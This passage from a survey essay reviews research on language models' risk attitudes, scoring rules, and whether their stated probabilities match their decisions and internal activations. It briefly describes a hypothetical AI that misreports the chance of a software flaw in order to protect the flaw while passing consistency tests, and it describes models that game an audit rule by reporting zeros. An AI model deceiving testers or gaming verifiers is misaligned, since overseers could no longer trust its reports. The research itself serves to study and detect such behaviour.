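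A consistency test by Damani and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. They sampled several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence the model gave to each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so consistent probabilities add up to at most 1. On HotpotQA, the totals clustered around 1. On unfamiliar questions they often exceeded 1, so the model was giving high confidence to contradictory answers.

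In a follow-up, *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list several answers at once, each with its own confidence. The reward is 1 point for every right answer minus the average squared error of the confidences, so a deliberate error still doesn't increase the reward. When the model listed three diagnoses per medical case, an average of 0.77 were right, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained on single answers, though the first diagnosis was right less often (43% against 55%). For questions with one right answer, a further reward for correct formatting requires the confidences to add up to at most 1. A model can meet that requirement by adjusting the last number on its list, so a total within that limit is weaker evidence of consistent credences than it was when the model rated each answer separately.

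## Tests of whether models have risk attitudes and follow a stated scoring rule

A trained model might adjust its reports as a risk-averse forecaster does, by comparing the scores each report could receive. Researchers test for this with methods from economics. Some offer a model choices between gambles and look for a utility function that explains its choices. Others describe a scoring rule in the prompt and check whether the model's answers change when the rule does.

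### Fitting a utility function to choices between gambles

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters thousands of choices between two gambles. For example, a model might choose between a 60% chance of $500 with a 40% chance of $200, and a 30% chance of $1,000 with a 70% chance of $50. They fitted several families of utility functions to each model's choices and measured how often the best one predicted choices they had left out of the fitting.

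The best function predicted 94% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 83% of those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 60% of those of a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Guessing would get about 50%, so it makes little sense to call the reasoning model risk-averse or risk-seeking. Even for the Qwen model, accuracy fell to 69% on questions where both gambles had the same expected value, which are the questions that isolate an attitude to risk.

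The utility function that best fitted the Qwen model has constant relative risk aversion, which means that an extra dollar is worth x^(−γ) to someone who has x dollars. A γ of 0 is risk-neutral, and a γ of 0.5 gives square-root utility. The model's estimated γ was 0.564, so it was slightly more risk-averse than the forecaster with square-root utility.

As an illustration, suppose this model had a credence of 0.9, received 1 − (r − y)² dollars for its report, and valued those dollars as it valued the gambles. The first-order condition for a risk-averse reporter then gives

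r/(1 − r) = 9 × [(1 − r²)/(1 − (1 − r)²)]^0.564

The solution is r = 0.83. The fit's 94% interval for γ, from 0.46 to 0.62, gives reports from 0.82 to 0.84. This is how much the Qwen model would shade its forecasts if its choices between gambles carried over to them, but nobody has shown that it reports this way.

### Loss aversion and the wording of the question

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested nine models for loss aversion by having them choose between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with gains and losses from £0.20 to £12. Estimates of λ, the weight on losses relative to gains, ran from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with a standard human estimate of about 2.25. The simplest version of Offerman and Palley's model divides the reporter's odds by λ, so a credence of 0.9 would lead to reports between 0.85 and 0.91 for these language models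 and 0.80 for a typical person.

Five of the nine models followed expected value closely, taking the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. When the two options had equal expected value, most models usually took the sure amount, so their caution showed mainly in ties, where it did not lower their expected payoff. Some models followed expected value less closely. GPT-4o mini, for example, took the gamble 54% of the time even when it had the lower expected value.

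Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each outcome would feel, from −50 to +50, but did not treat the ratings as evidence of feelings. When models rated one outcome per prompt, they often gave strong ratings even to small sums, and eight of the nine generally rated gains more intensely than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, their ratings became nearly proportional to the money. A utility function estimated from these ratings could therefore be a steep curve or an almost straight line for the same model, depending on whether it rated the outcomes separately or together. The ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the amounts of money did.

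The story around a gamble also affects how much risk models take. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models a choice of three options with equal expected values but different risks. In one scenario, a coach must pick a strategy with two minutes left in a championship game. The models chose the safest strategy 89% of the time when the score was tied and the riskiest 86% of the time when the team was 15 points behind. A scenario about changing careers had the opposite effect. The models chose the safe option 42% of the time when the prompt described an opportunity and 87% when it described a threat. In a separate test with two of the models, the effect disappeared when Payne stated the options in purely mathematical terms.

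These results are consistent with the finding that models mostly follow expected value, because Payne's options always had equal expected value and a model that maximized it could have picked any of them. The coach's situation also differs in more than its wording. A team that is about to lose has good reason to gamble, because losing by a few more points hardly matters. The experiment does show that a model's choices in one story are a poor guide to its choices in another with the same numbers.

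### Whether caution carries over from one task to another

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, argue that caution carries over from one task to another. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone, sorted patients by urgency and invested money. In each task they rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how boldly they acted at each rating. This distinguishes a model that rates the danger higher from one that acts more cautiously at the same rating.

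Five of the six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Sun and colleagues found perfect agreement only after leaving Grok 4 out. With all six models, the drone ranking had a correlation of just 0.33 with each of the others, which could easily be chance. The models also reported the danger ratings themselves, so a model that overstated danger but acted on a lower estimate would look bolder than it was.

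In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these tests, on current models. In the basic version, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. They estimate the sure amount at which the model switches, called the certainty equivalent. A risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount in a tie switches between 9 and 10, so its estimate is about 9.5. For OpenAI's full-size models, the estimate rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

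The newer models also gave steadier answers. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded the prompt in 37 ways and added irrelevant sentences to it in 31 other versions. The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed, but Claude Opus 5's shifted by about 0.9 tokens across the rewordings and 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time.

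Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that most new models are steady because they calculate the expected value, which doesn't depend on how the question is phrased. Older models fit this explanation, since they came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt let them reason before answering or showed all the amounts together. If so, the steadiness comes from a procedure that models apply to numbers in a prompt and may not reflect a lasting attitude to risk.

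The procedure does not cover every case. When the tokens went to different recipients, the table gives certainty equivalents for only five of the nine models.

| Model | The model itself | A human | Another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

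GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were also more risk-averse at higher stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for gambles worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would accept a sure amount about 8% below the expected value. For Claude Sonnet 5, this discount grew from about 10% to 24%.

In realistic scenarios, most models stayed close to risk-neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen. In one, an AI system could accept a guaranteed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of getting 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14, explaining that oversight catches its errors and that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If that explanation is accurate, the choice has little to do with risk, because the model did not treat more autonomy as better. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish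 disliking risk from placing little value on more of what is offered. They also tested only even odds, so the results don't show how models treat the small probabilities for which the choice of scoring rule matters most.

Sun and colleagues describe risk attitude as a stable property of a model, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues find that it depends on the recipient, the stakes and the setting. Both can be right about what they measured, because models can keep the same ranking while all becoming more cautious. But a forecaster's client needs to know how much risk attitude distorts the forecasts, and can't learn that from a stable ranking.

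### Answering under a stated score

A model that calculates expected values should be able to use a scoring rule described in its prompt. Yamin and colleagues compare a plain request for a probability with one that announces the Brier score, but most tests use a simpler quiz from Kalai and colleagues, in which the model answers or abstains. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) uses a version in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t, so t is again the threshold for answering.

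Moon tested twelve versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of t = 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", raised this to 91%. This increase does not show that the models had become careful, because their abstention rate did not rise with the threshold as it should have. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. In the worst case, 40% of a model's decisions across thresholds were inconsistent with any fixed credence, because the model declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one.

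The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their chance of being right. To check, Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. These small models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, so they failed to apply the rule even when told the probability.

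Larger models have also responded weakly to penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered ten models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer that ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which they were mostly wrong. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, but an honest reporter's wouldn't, since a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

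*I-CALM* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini responded to the reward for abstaining but not to the penalty for wrong answers. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, 42% of its answers to a set of factual questions were wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 should have limited it to answers it was more than 99.4% sure of, but the share of wrong answers stayed at 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 cut that share to 29%, although the model should then have stopped answering. According to Moon, the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study did better, abstaining more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would still have scored higher by never answering.

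*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a proper scoring rule. A model answers a question and reports, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. A verifier then changes some of the parts, measures how often the answer changes, and scores the reports by squared error.

The model's best report depends on how the verifier chooses what to check. Suppose changing one part alters the answer half the time, and the verifier tries three changes. The observed share varies by chance, so even an honest report of 0.5 loses 0.083 on average if the verifier checks it. If the verifier mostly checks parts that the model calls important, the model can avoid this loss by reporting 0 for everything. If the choice of checks doesn't depend on the report, honest reports score best on average. Zhang and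 colleagues confirmed this with a program that maximizes the expected score. It reported 37% of the influences as zero when the verifier mostly checked parts the program called important, and none when the choice of checks didn't depend on the report. When the verifier reserved 10% of its checks for parts chosen regardless of the report, about 98% of the program's reports were truthful.

Five commercial models then chose from a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed each report's expected reward, they almost always chose the highest, reporting zeros under the first policy and the truth under the second. They only had to compare a few numbers, because the prompt told them to pick the highest reward shown. When the prompt described only the policy, they chose the truthful report much less often. This task was harder because a model had to work out what the policy rewarded and know which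 parts of the input had influenced its answer. In a repeated version with feedback on the score, the models moved in the direction the incentives favored, though less completely than the program did.

Stating a strictly proper scoring rule in a prompt does not show the model which report maximizes its expected score or give it practice in finding that report. The model could easily choose the best report from a list of every possible report's expected score, but the experimenter would need to know the model's credence to write that list.

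### From described payments to a training score

A model that reads about a payment receives nothing, and its weights stay the same unless someone later trains on its answer. The closest human comparison is the flat-fee group in Burkina Faso, but those people could imagine what the money in their table would mean to them. A model may respond to a described payment by calculating, by following patterns in human writing about money, or by following instructions as it was trained to, and none of these requires it to value the score.

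A model's choices between gambles are also weak evidence about the score used to train it. Wang, Li and Chen showed this indirectly by training models to imitate six utility functions, using pairs of preferred and rejected choices. One function was strongly risk-seeking, and the others were risk-averse to varying degrees, at least over gains. After training, the Qwen model's choices agreed with the target function 87% to 98% of the time. The training objective had the same form in every case, and only the choices labeled as preferred differed. The models' attitudes to money therefore came from the examples and don't show that one copy liked risk in its training score while another disliked it.

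The gamble prompts also state the probabilities, as the urn problem does, so they don't show how a model would report its own estimate. The Qwen model might report 0.83, as calculated, when a prompt states a 90% chance and offers dollars for accuracy, but we couldn't infer from that what number it would give when a user simply asks how likely it is to rain.

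## Tests of reported probabilities against the model's own decisions

Researchers can compare a model's reported probability with its decisions, instead of relying on an incentive to make it report its credence. They ask for a probability, such as the chance that a patient has heart disease. In a separate conversation, they ask for a decision that should depend on that probability, such as whether to diagnose the patient with heart disease. Then they check whether a reporter with a single credence could have given both answers. If not, the model didn't base its decision on the probability it reported.

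### What would count as a model's credence

The check needs some account of what a credence is in a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, begin by arguing that the usual methods fail because a model can't receive the money that a scoring rule promises and might not care about it. They also reject the argument that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word, since tracking what is true may be one way to predict words well.

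They propose looking inside the model for a representation that marks claims as true or false, or as more or less likely. To count as belief-like, it should meet four requirements:

- Accuracy: the values are mostly right about plain facts that the model should know. If they are credences, they do well under a strictly proper score.
- Coherence: they roughly obey the laws of probability and don't change when someone rephrases the claim.
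- Uniformity: the same way of reading them works for different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on them to determine its output, as someone relies on a belief.

Each requirement is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's internal activity, and on common facts it was right more than 80% of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The classifier had evidently relied on something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones. Coherence is also insufficient alone, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as a representation of what is true.

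Other philosophers hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses this view, called interpretationism, to motivate its experiments. Because the view doesn't require any particular internal representation, outsiders can test whether a model has beliefs in this sense without access to its internals.

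### Two conditions on reports and decisions

Yamin and colleagues turned the use requirement into a test that needs only a model's outputs. They ask what would have to be true of the reports and decisions if the model were a "perturbed utility maximizer", a reporter that pursues some goal but may choose imprecisely. Suppose it has a credence p that the patient is ill. The expected utility of action a is

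V_a(p) = p · u(a, 1) + (1 − p) · u(a, 0)

The model picks a probability q_a for each action so as to maximize

Σ q_a V_a(p) − C(q)

and then draws its action using those probabilities. C is a strictly convex function that usually keeps it from always taking the best action. One choice of C gives the noisy softmax reporter, and another gives a model that training penalizes for leaving its reference policy. The utility function u can be anything that depends only on the action and the outcome. If it could also depend on the patient's other details, some u would fit any behavior at all.

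The first condition is that the decision gives no further information about the outcome once we know the report. Suppose a model reports 0.3 for each of 100 patients and diagnoses 40 of them. Of those 40, 20 are ill, as are 10 of the other 60. The reports are calibrated, because 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But the decisions add information, because 50% of the diagnosed patients are ill, compared with 17% of the others. If the model's credence had been 0.3 for every patient, it could have diagnosed some and not others only at random, and random decisions wouldn't pick out the ill patients.

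Risk aversion can't explain a failure of this kind. Yamin and colleagues prove that the condition also holds for reporters with loss aversion and probability weighting, as long as the patient's details affect the decision only through the credence. But noise in the report can cause one. If credences of 0.2 and 0.4 are both sometimes reported as 0.3, the decisions will help distinguish them even though the reporter isn't trying to hide anything.

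The second condition is that choices move consistently with reports. Let d_a = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), which is how much better action a is if the patient is ill than if she is healthy. As the credence rises, the average of d_a over the model's choices must not fall:

1. Let q be the choice probabilities at credence p, and q′ those at a higher credence p′. Since q is the best choice at p, Σ q_a V_a(p) − C(q) ≥ Σ q′_a V_a(p) − C(q′). At p′ the same inequality holds with q and q′ exchanged.
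2. Adding the two inequalities cancels C and leaves Σ (q′_a − q_a)[V_a(p′) − V_a(p)] ≥ 0.
3. The bracket equals (p′ − p)d_a, and p′ − p is positive, so Σ q′_a d_a ≥ Σ q_a d_a.

Because C is strictly convex, the average must rise whenever the choice probabilities change. So with two actions, the model never becomes less likely to diagnose as its reported probability rises. With a third action, such as deferring to someone else, the tester doesn't know the values of d_a, so they look for a set of values that makes the average rise throughout.

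### What a black-box test can't detect

Yamin and colleagues also prove a converse: if both conditions hold, some near-rational reporter whose credence equals the report would produce the same reports, decisions and outcomes. A tester who sees only those data and assumes nothing about the model's utilities therefore has no further conditions to check. The converse requires C to be convex, though not necessarily strictly convex.

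So a model can pass while systematically misreporting. For example, it might halve every credence before reporting it and diagnose patients when its real credence exceeds 0.5. Its data would look the same as those of an honest reporter who diagnoses above 0.25. The risk-averse forecaster who reports 0.74 for a credence of 0.8 would also pass, because her reports, like the model's, still rise with her credences. The test can detect distortions that merge different credences into one report, such as loss aversion that turns every credence from 0.29 to 0.71 into a report of 0.5.

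Yamin and colleagues stress that passing means only that the test has failed to disprove the report, and that a sufficiently sophisticated model could still be deceiving the tester. For example, the AI system that reports a 0.01 chance that some software is flawed, in order to protect the flaw, could also approve the software whenever someone asks for a decision. Its decisions would then add no information to its reports, and both conditions could hold.

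### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the test to the diagnosis of heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They used patient data for the first two and probability models built by a pediatric expert for the others. GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout each judged 200 cases per task five times. For every case, the model gave a probability in one conversation and chose in another whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

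The first condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, and recalibrating the reports didn't help. To measure the failure's size, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the report alone, then from the report and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error, averaged over the four tasks. The last two columns show the typical spread of a model's answers to the same question, and how much the answers typically changed when the prompt said they would be scored by squared error.

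| Model | Error reduction from adding the decision | Tasks with strictly consistent choices | Spread of repeated reports | Change under the Brier prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The averages combine tasks with very different results. On diabetes, the decision reduced the error by about 30% for Llama and by less than 1% for the other three. On heart disease, the reduction ranged from about 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning to 22% for DeepSeek-R1. The reduction was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations, so the reports often contained nearly all the information in the decisions. Repeated reports varied by about 0.1, so some of the extra information in the decisions may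 also come from noise in the reports.

Choices were strictly consistent with reports in nine of the 16 combinations. Six others were compatible with the weaker version of the second condition, which allows the average to stay level. The remaining combination, Llama on fever, was a clear violation.

Announcing the Brier score changed the reports of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 no more than asking the same question again did. An honest reporter would respond this way, but so would a model that ignored the announcement. Llama's reports changed by about twice their ordinary variation, so they depended on the wording of the request.

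The researchers separately checked whether the models' probabilities were coherent. A model's probability of heart disease should equal the average of its probabilities of heart disease in each age group, weighted by the probability it gives each group. All the models usually differed from this average by much more than a simple statistical model did, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence in money, by finding sets of bets that would guarantee a profit against anyone who traded at the model's probabilities. For GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts of stock prices, the guaranteed profit averaged only 0.2% of the amount staked, but rounding could explain at most 0.005%.

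### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat each answer, including the stated probability, as a noisy sign of one underlying number. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three of the questions were about how likely the event was, and the other 13 required decisions. The researchers then inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

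For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Allowing two underlying numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions much less accurately.

Smolin and Wilder also found that capable models' decisions contained little information about the outcome beyond what the models' underlying probabilities provided. Their check is easier to pass than Yamin and colleagues', because Smolin and Wilder inferred those probabilities partly from the decisions themselves.

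Some of the questions set a threshold for acting, which makes it possible to detect a model that reports half its real credence. One prompt told the model to recommend screening if the probability was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 if she wasn't, and a third made a missed case four times as bad as a needless test. All three imply a threshold of 20%. A model that halved its reports but decided using its real credence would seem to act at a reported probability of 10%. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model for which the researchers plotted these thresholds, acted close to the instructed ones. Weaker models deviated more and often required a higher probability to accept a bet, which may reflect risk aversion.

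Another experiment suggests that a model's credence is partly specific to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several chains of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each chain. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the chains. These models may therefore have no definite credence until they finish reasoning. A probability and a decision from separate conversations can disagree because the model reached a different estimate in each.

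### Separating bad estimates from bad choices

A poor decision can come from a poor estimate or from poor use of a good one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two by using problems with known probabilities and stated costs. Their measure is regret, the extra expected cost of a decision compared with the best one:

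- Belief loss is the regret the model would have if it acted on its reported probability.
- The optimization residual is the regret of its actual decision minus the belief loss.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.3, a false alarm has a loss of 4 and a missed event has a loss of 6. The expected loss is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 for warning and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for staying silent. Warning is best only when the probability is above 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4. A model that reports 0.3 but warns has a belief loss of 0, because its report implies the better decision, and a residual of 1, because its actual decision adds 1 to the expected loss. A model that reports 0.5 but stays silent has a belief loss of 1 and a residual of −1, because its decision was better than the one its report implied. The negative residual suggests that it used a different probability when it decided.

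Each model received a table of past cases and estimated the chance of a positive outcome in a new one. In separate prompts it made nine decisions, with penalties that set the threshold for acting at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If a model acts at every threshold up to 0.6 and at none from 0.7 upward, its decisions imply a credence between 0.6 and 0.7. These decisions are nine of the tickets that make up a scoring rule, offered one at a time. The method assumes that the model's decisions depend only on its credence and the stated penalties. A model that gave missed cases more weight than the prompt specified would seem to have a higher credence than it does.

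The decisions reveal a single credence only if the model switches once. With five features in the table, GPT-5.5 switched once in every case with medium reasoning and in 84% of cases without reasoning, while Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so in 45%. When a model switched only once, the revealed credences closely matched the reported probabilities for the strongest reasoning models and matched less well for the others.

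The next table gives average regret for the five-feature problems, where 1 is the largest possible regret for a decision.

| Model | Reasoning | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimization residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | high | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | minimal | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
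| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | none | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the residuals of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash but hardly changed their belief loss. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 no advantage. Some of the belief loss may come from models reading the table differently. The true chance depended only on how many features were present, while a model might reasonably look for past cases with exactly the same features. Using that method as the standard lowered average regret by a quarter.

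To find out why some decisions didn't match the reported probability, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability it had reported, without the data, and asked it to decide again. With reasoning, its decisions matched the probability every time, compared with 98.4% when it decided from the data in a separate conversation. The few earlier mismatches therefore probably arose because the model based its decision on a different probability from the one it reported. Without reasoning, agreement stayed at about 88%, so the model often failed to apply the costs even when given the probability.

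### Better reports without better decisions

Sun and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen3-8B on tables like these, on hail forecasts and on clinical notes. They rewarded one copy for accurate probabilities, using 1 minus the squared distance from the true chance, and another for good decisions. The table shows the changes from the untrained model. In the last column, the model first reported a probability and could see it when deciding. In the other columns, it reported the probability and made the decision in separate conversations.

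| Task | Trained on | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Total regret | Total regret, report visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | probabilities | −0.045 | +0.014 | −0.031 | −0.046 |
| Tables | decisions | −0.013 | −0.002 | −0.015 | −0.010 |
| Hail | probabilities | −0.125 | +0.101 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Hail | decisions | −0.020 | −0.165 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Clinical notes | probabilities | −0.079 | +0.054 | −0.025 | −0.037 |
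| Clinical notes | decisions | −0.035 | −0.145 | −0.180 | −0.073 |

On the hail task, training on probabilities made the reported probabilities much better but improved separate decisions only a fifth as much. Training on decisions improved the decisions more than the reported probabilities. In a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, training on probabilities had no clear effect on separate decisions about tables and clinical notes, and it made hail decisions worse.

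If the model's reported probabilities and its decisions had come from the same credence, and the model had used that credence well, improving it should have improved both. Instead, training on a squared-error reward seems to have changed mainly how the model reports probabilities, and not the estimates it uses to make decisions. The model's difficulty in applying costs may also have kept better estimates from improving its decisions, and both models are small.

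A third kind of training rewarded accurate reports and then, in the same conversation, decisions that fit them. On hail, this lowered total regret by 0.122 when the report was visible but by only 0.008 when it wasn't, so the model had mostly learned to use the number it had already reported. Training on a mix of standalone probability questions and standalone decision questions worked better, lowering total regret by 0.159 in separate conversations. This doesn't prove that the two kinds of answer reflect the same credence, since the model could have learned each skill independently.

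### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can make another comparison, using probes like the one that judged the Llama model's trivia answers. The simplest probes are linear and turn a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. Researchers fit the weights to labels such as whether each answer was right.

Probes often predict correctness better than the model's own statements. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 study of a model trained to forecast events, the probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Forecasts the model stated at 0.93 came true only 70% of the time. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that probes outperform stated confidence in three subject areas, and that probes are better calibrated when they read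 activations after the model has worked out a solution.

Better calibration alone is weak evidence of a hidden credence, because the probe was trained on the outcomes. Anyone with the same outcomes could change every stated 0.93 to 0.70 without looking inside the model. Better ranking is stronger evidence, because remapping stated confidences can't separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe trained on trivia questions improved both calibration and ranking, and it stayed well calibrated on other factual questions. On mathematics problems it could still rank answers, but its probabilities no longer matched the success rates, so it only partly met the uniformity requirement.

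A probe may also detect something simpler than the model's estimate of its own answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares probes with simple predictors such as the length of the answer and the difficulty of the question. Early in the reasoning, hidden activity added little to these predictors in comparisons between different questions, though it still helped to separate two answers to the same question. However, simple features of the text don't explain every result. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that the words and lengths of the question and answer alone predicted whether a model would change its answer little better than chance.

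Information that a probe reads almost perfectly may have no bearing on the answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted errors into earlier steps of arithmetic problems and gave the problems to small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A probe could tell corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUC above 0.98, but among the corrupted problems it was near chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. The models' stated confidences were no better. They collapsed to two extreme values, and the error rate was about the same at both. So neither the probe's output nor the stated confidence was a useful credence in the answer.

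Probes can also track how an estimate changes. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models played repeated games against an opponent of unknown type. As new evidence came in during early rounds, the probabilities that researchers decoded from the models' activations followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the probabilities the models stated. Both got worse as the games went on.

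To show that a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to connect that information to the model's behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered multiple-choice questions explained 39% of the variation in its stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a confidence computed from its token probabilities. These two confidence measures predicted when the model would abstain, and activations that indicated whether the answer was correct did not improve the prediction. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a related experiment by Kumaran, who altered a Gemma model's activations along a direction specific to stated confidence and changed how often it abstained. This is better evidence that the model uses the information than a probe's accuracy is, because the change in activations caused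 the change in behavior.

The internal signal that best predicts correctness may not be the one that produces the stated probability. *Not One Belief* also cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction a probe uses to predict accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the direction behind stated confidence. Moving the activations along one would then barely affect the other. If the Gemma result holds more widely, a model's decision to abstain may follow its stated confidence even when a probe can extract a more accurate estimate from elsewhere in the network.
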